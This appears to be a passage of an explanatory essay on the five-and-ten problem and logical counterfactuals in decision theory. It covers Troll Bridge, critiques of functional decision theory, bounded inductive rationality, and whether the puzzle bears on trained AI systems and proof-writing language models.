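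The paper does reject a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used some other decision function and then imitates the best one. It argues that in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. To keep the prediction consistent with its choice, the agent must imagine that function behaving like a different one, which is again impossible. This argument is convincing for a copy in another room, which would keep running the old program if only the agent's own program were different. It is weaker for a predictor who studied the agent beforehand, because studying a different agent would have caused the predictor to make a different prediction.

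Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, took a similar approach in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020). A robot reads its source code, A, takes action X, and later asks what would have happened if it had taken Y. No coherent world contains a robot with code A that takes Y in that situation, but a robot with some other code, B, could take Y, and it would have read B instead of A. Taylor calls this view "policy-dependent source code", because the code the robot sees depends on its whole policy, including what it does after looking. A proof that code A leads to X no longer distorts the value of Y, since a robot that took Y would not have code A. Taylor concludes that such an agent needs no chicken rule.

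A commenter objected that the most plausible coherent world may be very unlike the real one. Suppose an agent has repeatedly faced a choice in which going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. A program that goes right despite this experience is peculiar, and it may belong to a peculiar world. If going right tends to yield 100 in such worlds, the agent will go right and get 5 in the real one.

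Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals require imagining something stranger: a program that maximizes its payoff yet goes right when left is plainly better. Taylor's alternative, that the agent is not a pure maximizer, does seem easier to imagine, but it could still be a poor guide to the action's payoff. Taylor accepted that the other worlds could be "weird in a problematic way", compared the difficulty to the Smoking Lesion, and did not consider the theory worked out.

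An agent can also treat alternatives as possible by ignoring some of what it knows. With the two bills, it could ignore everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten otherwise. Every value of p is then consistent with what it still knows, and p = 0 earns the most. On this view, the chicken rule lets an agent act as though it had forgotten its own program. But it is hard to choose what to forget. If the present choice determines which offers come later, the agent has to remember that it will choose sensibly among those offers, and it may be able to deduce its present choice from that.

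### Whether impossible suppositions have any content

The standard philosophical theory of counterfactuals doesn't help an agent that has to suppose something impossible. On that theory, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the closest possible worlds where A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the counterfactual is true whatever B is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* gives a formal version in which a sentence is impossible exactly when a contradiction would hold if it were true.

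On the standard theory, a counterfactual is true whenever its antecedent is impossible. Williamson illustrates this in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* with whales. Whales are mammals by nature, so "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be different" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is" are both true. For a program that takes the five, "if it took the ten, it would get $10" and "if it took the ten, it would get $0" are both true in the same way. An agent would therefore be no better off using this counterfactual instead of the material conditional.

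Some philosophers reply by adding impossible worlds, in which some truths of logic or mathematics fail, and asking what is true in the closest ones. The sentence about encryption can then be true and its opposite false, but the answer depends on which impossible worlds are close.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the natural answer does not suit FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares use 6288 + 1048 = 7336 as an example of a logical fact. In a world where that sum is false, MacAskill says, either mathematics is radically different or every mathematical sentence is true. Since the laws of nature depend on mathematics, such a world might not contain atoms. FDT requires a world where only one program's output and whatever depends on it are different.

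Schwarz raises related problems. Mathematicians often suppose something impossible in order to refute it, such as that there is a largest prime, and they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes would imply that the second box is empty, contains a million dollars and contains a round square. An agent that supposes a false output while remaining certain of basic arithmetic also has beliefs that violate the laws of probability, because it gives probability 1 to axioms that refute its supposition. Finally, it is unclear what the agent may hold fixed, since if FDT's output in one problem were different, its output in another might be too.

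Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. They can't define an operation that makes a logical sentence true and updates everything else, so they assume that the agent already has a graph of what depends on what. They write that finding that structure from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they don't know whether Pearl's framework can accommodate it.

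They still consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory, and that people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician does not yet know which side is contradictory, while the five-and-ten agent fails because it can find out.

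MacAskill's most far-reaching objection is that there is no fact about which physical processes run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might work like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the two calculators compute different functions, but if it means the opposite, they compute the same function in different notation. Nothing about the machines themselves determines which reading is right. By the same reasoning, nothing determines whether Newcomb's predictor runs the agent's algorithm, so FDT makes no definite recommendation. Under a loose enough reading, part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

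A later reply, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, drops the question of whether two algorithms are really the same. It counts two processes as equivalent if relabelling their inputs and outputs makes them match, a test both calculators pass. The agent acts on a match only if it can find it, check it and gain from using it, which excludes the US economy. Otherwise it follows causal decision theory, so it would take the ten. This avoids counterpossibles, but agents that differ in their ability to find matches can then legitimately make different decisions in the same situation. The post also acknowledges that the approach may partly rely on human judgement about when a match exists, where it should use a formal rule.

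### Predicting one's own choice

Another objection is that a deliberating agent should not predict its own action. The philosopher Isaac Levi took this position because he thought an option is no longer open to an agent that is certain it will not take it. Alan Hájek and James Joyce disagree. People often have good evidence about what they will choose, and some versions of causal decision theory rely on the agent's probabilities for its own actions.

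Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case in which Joyce uses such probabilities. A man in Damascus learns that Death, a perfect predictor, will be wherever he is tomorrow. He can stay, or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values survival at $1,000,000. A causal agent prefers to flee if it expects to stay, and to stay if it expects to flee. Under Joyce's procedure, the agent adjusts its probabilities until both options look equally good, which happens at a 50.05% chance of staying and a 49.95% chance of fleeing. An agent that assigned no probabilities to its own actions could not follow this procedure.

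Levi's position would remove the five-and-ten problem, since the spurious proof depends on the agent ruling out one of its own actions. But a program that reasons about its own code may find such a proof whether or not it should. The chicken rule can be seen as enforcing Levi's ban for proof-based agents. It is narrower than the ban because it only prevents the agent from proving that it will not take some action, and the agent can still hold probabilities about what it will do.

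Certainty about one's own action might also be harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an evidential agent certain that it will take the $1 cannot consider taking the $100, and therefore takes the $1. Schwarz replies that many theorists allow probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, and that even if the value of taking the $100 were undefined, this would be no reason to prefer the $1. This reply removes the formal obstacle, but the agent still needs some reason to correctly value the action it doesn't take.

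Causal decision theorists face their own puzzle about determinism. If the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together fix every choice, then a different choice would have required a different past or a violation of the laws. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz describes two clashing intuitions, that no law would have been violated if you had chosen differently and that the initial conditions would have been the same. Standard theories have to reject one of them, and philosophers have used this to construct counterexamples to causal decision theory. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) proposes a theory that keeps both, but Schwarz is not convinced that it works.

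The worlds in this puzzle, which have a different past or a small breach of physical law, are logically coherent. The puzzle about programs involves an incoherent world, in which a given program returns something other than what it returns. The agent has to consider incoherent worlds only if it identifies itself with a particular program and holds that program fixed.

### Counterfactuals without facts

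If nobody can say what makes a logical counterfactual true, perhaps nothing does. Taylor's essay describes this view, "counterfactual nonrealism", which she had held before turning to policy-dependent source code. On this view, there are only the actions an agent takes and the observations it receives. Before acting, the agent doesn't know what it will do, and it can use material conditionals to compare its options. After it acts, or for a more powerful reasoner, the conditionals about untaken actions are all vacuously true. This makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. Spurious counterfactuals also return whenever an agent becomes sure of its action too early.

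In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant had already argued that even if counterfactuals are merely subjective, this does not explain how agents use them to decide. Demski tried to supply that explanation in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) by looking for rules that counterfactuals obey, similar to those of probability theory. Probabilities can be subjective and still obey rules, such as that the chances of rain and no rain add up to 1.

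One rule is that a counterfactual about the action an agent actually takes must agree with what happens, but this alone is too weak. Demski considers a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the big box. Suppose the agent believes that its choice has no influence on the big box. It takes only that box once, as an experiment, and receives $10. It concludes that it would have received $11 by taking both. It never observes what taking both would have yielded in that round, so it can keep this belief forever.

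Demski therefore wants a stricter rule: what an agent expects *if it were to* take an action should equal what it expects *given that* it takes the action. Demski argues that an agent that breaks this rule can be Dutch-booked, meaning that it will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose it money. Eisenstat, who had favoured the more permissive approach, came to agree. But the rule seems to lead back to evidential decision theory, which fails at Troll Bridge.

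Demski proposes keeping the two expectations equal in practice without calculating one from the other. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing is +10, and suppose PA proved that crossing yields −10. The expectation *given that* the agent crosses would fall to −10, but the counterfactual one could remain at +10. The agent would then cross because it expected a good outcome, so the troll would have no bad reason to punish and the bridge would hold. Assuming that PA proves an explosion therefore no longer implies an explosion, so Löb's theorem can't be used to derive that proof. Without the proof, both expectations can stay at +10, and they differ only in the hypothetical case where it exists.

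A troll could use the disagreement itself as its trigger. Demski considers this problem unfair because the troll would punish every agent that does not decide evidentially, and evidential agents don't cross anyway.

Demski described the problem as "mostly settled" if the mathematics worked out, but had not yet constructed an agent with these properties. One candidate would base its expectations on bets that are refunded if it does not take the action in question. The value of those bets would not depend on proofs about what the action implies. Demski thought this agent would probably still need the chicken rule. MIRI (2021) reported on the essay and also pointed readers to Alex Mennen's critique of one of its core arguments.

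## Whether the problem matters for trained AI systems

The agents that fail at the two bills and at Troll Bridge are mostly theoretical. Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data and feedback, and nobody writes into them a rule for acting on proofs. This suggests a simple argument that the five-and-ten problem doesn't matter for them:

1. The failure needs an agent that chooses by proving sentences about its own program.
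2. Trained systems learn what actions are worth from data and feedback.
3. Training would penalize a system that took the $5.
4. So trained systems will not have the problem.

Demski accepts much of this argument in *Troll Bridge*, which treats the bridge as a problem for agents that reason logically. But the argument has two gaps. One form of the failure doesn't require proofs, and training penalizes only detectable mistakes.

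### Failure without proofs

The Löbian derivation needs an agent that acts on proofs. Garrabrant's logical inductor takes the five without relying on proofs, because a rich trader keeps making bets about the ten that are never settled. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant calls the spurious counterfactuals of proof-based systems another manifestation of the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general pattern, in which a bad estimate makes the agent avoid an action, and avoiding it may remove the feedback that would correct the estimate.

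A very simple learner can get stuck in this way. Suppose a program keeps a running average of what each bill has paid and always takes the bill with the higher average. Its starting estimates are $5 for the five and $0 for the ten. It takes the five and receives $5, which leaves both estimates unchanged, so it takes the five again in every later round. This program has no information about its own code. Its mistake comes only from its starting estimates, and taking the ten once would correct it, whereas the Löbian agent reaches its mistake by valid reasoning.

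Training would not necessarily penalize this program. Reinforcement learning commonly strengthens actions that scored better than others the system tried. A system that has only ever taken the five has no higher score to compare it with, so $5 looks like the normal result. To correct this, training needs a round in which the system takes the ten, or an example in which a person does. Developers can easily supply either when the choice is between two banknotes, but doing so is much harder when nobody knows which action is better or when trying the alternative could do serious damage.

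### Reinforcement learners at the bridge

Demski considers a typical reinforcement learner, which explores at random and does no logical reasoning. It needs no chicken rule, because its choices don't depend on what can be proved about its actions. The troll can still interfere by blowing up the bridge whenever the learner crosses in order to explore. Every exploratory crossing then fails, so the learner may never discover that an ordinary crossing is safe.

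This resembles Troll Bridge, but Demski does not count it as a real case because the outcome depends on the learner's initial expectations. If the learner starts out expecting a high enough reward from crossing, it crosses for that reason. The troll leaves the bridge intact, and the learner gets its reward and keeps crossing. The logical agent, by contrast, becomes certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses, however likely it thought a safe crossing was beforehand.

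Demski also tries a harsher troll, which destroys the bridge unless the agent's record of successful crossings justifies another one. Every learner fails, since an agent can't cross safely without a record and can't build a record without crossing safely. Demski finds this uninteresting, because a learner that fails every time it tries to cross is right to stop trying.

The concession applies only to learners that do no logical reasoning. The logical inductor that stops crossing once it finds the Löbian proof also learns from experience, but it lets a proof override what it has learned. So the problem may still affect a system that learned its behaviour, depending on what the system does when an argument contradicts its experience.

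### Judging actions by tested promises

Standard decision theory assumes that an agent knows every logical truth. If such an agent is offered a choice between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, it should work out the digit. Real agents can't, so *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers agents that face a long series of decisions and learn from experience to choose well.

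In each round the agent picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also has a collection of hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" meets two conditions:

- Its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may go on rejecting it only for a good reason. It must test the hypothesis by following its advice, and the total of rewards minus promises on those tests must fall without limit.

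Oesterheld and colleagues mention the puzzle about self-knowledge only in passing, but their theory gives an answer for the two bills if the choice is repeated. Let the five be a reward of 0.5 and the ten a reward of 1, and consider a hypothesis that recommends the ten and predicts a reward of 1. An agent that always takes the five and expects 0.5 rejects this hypothesis in every round, so the theory requires the agent to test it. Each test yields exactly 1, so the total of rewards minus predictions stays at zero. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only finitely many times, and after that its estimate must be 1. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, its average reward must also be 1, which requires taking the ten in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

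Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction, in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that the ten is worthless bids low, so, unlike in Garrabrant's market, it can't stop one that promises more from winning. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that adds up without limit, so an optimistic hypothesis that starts with little wealth will eventually have enough to bid.

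The theory defines only the reward that the agent actually receives, not the rewards it would have received from other options. This lets it handle a problem that an agent that knows every logical truth cannot solve. The first option gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would take the first option would prefer the second, and an agent that knew it would take the second would prefer the first, so no such agent can both choose optimally and know its choice. Over repeated rounds, a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first option.

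The same reasoning leads the agent to cross in the simplest version of Troll Bridge. If PA is consistent, every crossing succeeds, so a hypothesis that predicts a safe crossing is always correct. The Löbian proof can support only a rival hypothesis that predicts a low reward. A troll that punished test crossings could still disrupt the agent's learning, as it can with an ordinary reinforcement learner.

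These guarantees hold only in the long run. The agent may take the five many times before it settles on the ten, and the theory does not cover what it should do if it faces the choice only once. Each test is also an action with real consequences. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the theory can help anyone build better systems.

Learning may also make the choice between decision theories less important. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation between researchers from MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Demski argued that evidential and causal agents that learn from experience will mostly act the same way in Newcomb's problem. Both learn to take one box if the predictor knows the agent's choice better than the agent does, and two boxes if it doesn't, though the causal agent needs some contentious assumptions to learn to take one. Demski thought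 that the two kinds of theory really differ in Troll Bridge.

### A gap in the theory of choice

The puzzle's defenders don't expect real machines to take the five, so the argument from trained systems is not a strong objection to their view. Demski and Garrabrant write that they are not worried about intelligent machines getting into trouble by inferring their own actions. They are interested in the puzzle because existing theories can't explain how an agent works out the consequences of its actions, even when it knows everything about the world and only has to choose the larger sum. They do not imagine that anyone will write future AI systems in formal logic, and they usually don't connect a puzzle directly to a particular failure. Bensinger, in *Comment on decision theory*, likewise says that MIRI's aim was to fill gaps in the understanding of good reasoning.

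In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski also says that such cases need not be common and that the problem is not high on the list of concerns. The one catastrophic scenario Demski offers involves alien superintelligences trolling an AI built by humans. Demski calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning" in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* because evidential decision theory gives a silly answer to it. Outlandish examples help expose such flaws because it is hard to work out what a theory of counterfactuals recommends in a complicated, realistic case.

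Demski and Garrabrant compare the formal agent with a person who knows that they will take the $10. The person might answer "I'd have to be blind" when asked what would happen if they took the $5. This absurd answer is harmless because the person still takes the $10. A formal agent can make equally absurd predictions about taking the $10, and so take the $5 without being able to detect its mistake. Humans seem to avoid this mistake without effort, but nobody has written down how.

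Training offers a way around the missing theory. Choosing between the two bills looks easy from outside the problem, where an observer can put one agent after another into the same situation and see which gets the most money. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this outside view already divides the world into an agent and everything else, which solves most of the problem. Developers who train a network are in much the same position as the observer, since they adjust the network towards whatever scores well and don't need to know how it values the actions it rejects. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that evolution produced human brains without any such understanding.

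They worry about relying on a system that was found by search and that nobody understands. They illustrate this with a program that should only ever print 1, where printing 0 would be a catastrophe. Suppose nobody can read its code and the only evidence is its output. Some programs print 1 for an extremely long time before they print 0. To be sure of a program of a given length, an observer would have to wait for a number of 1s that grows faster than any computable function of that length. This is a worst case, and no one tests software to that standard. But it shows why good behaviour in training can't by itself guarantee good behaviour later, and why a theory of how the system chooses would be useful.

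Sceptics can accept all this and still doubt that the theory will be ready in time or apply to the systems people build. The first very powerful systems may look nothing like ideal reasoners. A common reply is that probability theory and game theory helped researchers design game-playing programs, which are also far from ideal. This is a fair precedent, but those theories were mature before anyone used them this way, and the theory of embedded agents still lacks an accepted account of its simplest example.

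### Models that write proofs

Since Demski and Garrabrant wrote about the problem, trained systems have become more like agents that reason logically. Language models now produce machine-checked proofs of new mathematical results.

The derivation of the Löbian failure needs the step "if there is a proof, the agent acts on it", so the ability to write proofs is not enough to produce the failure. For program A, this step follows from a few lines of code, but a large network has no such lines and may fail to find a valid proof or fail to act on it.

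A programmer could restore the missing step by writing software that follows a default plan unless a language model supplies a machine-checked proof that another plan is better. This is Fallenstein's meliorizer with a trained network as the proof searcher. If the proofs can refer to the software's own code, and the network reliably finds any suitable proof that exists, the argument about program A also applies to the software. Current models miss many proofs, which could protect such a system by accident. The danger would come from the software's rule for choosing a plan, regardless of how the network was trained.

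A model could make a looser form of the mistake without a formal proof. If it expects to choose one option, it might value the other by imagining what would have to be wrong with itself to choose that one, like the agent that avoids the right-hand path because only a damaged agent would take it. No published experiment seems to test language models for this. Asking models whether they would take one box in Newcomb's problem, or how well they can predict their own answers, does not test it, because the mistake lies in how a prediction changes the value a model gives the other option. An experiment could ask a model to value two options, ask again after it has predicted its own choice, and check whether the rejected option loses value. It would have to rule out ordinary rationalization, since a model trained on human writing may talk down whatever it has decided against.

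The research community around these questions was already small in 2021, when Garrabrant remarked in the *MIRI/OP exchange* that whatever Demski said could count as the field's standard view. Demski followed the earlier work with the paper *Understanding Trust* in 2025. Debate over the foundations continues on LessWrong. Two posts from July 2026 that link to the exchange propose recasting the forum's decision theory as "commitment theory" and object to doing decision theory without metaphysics.
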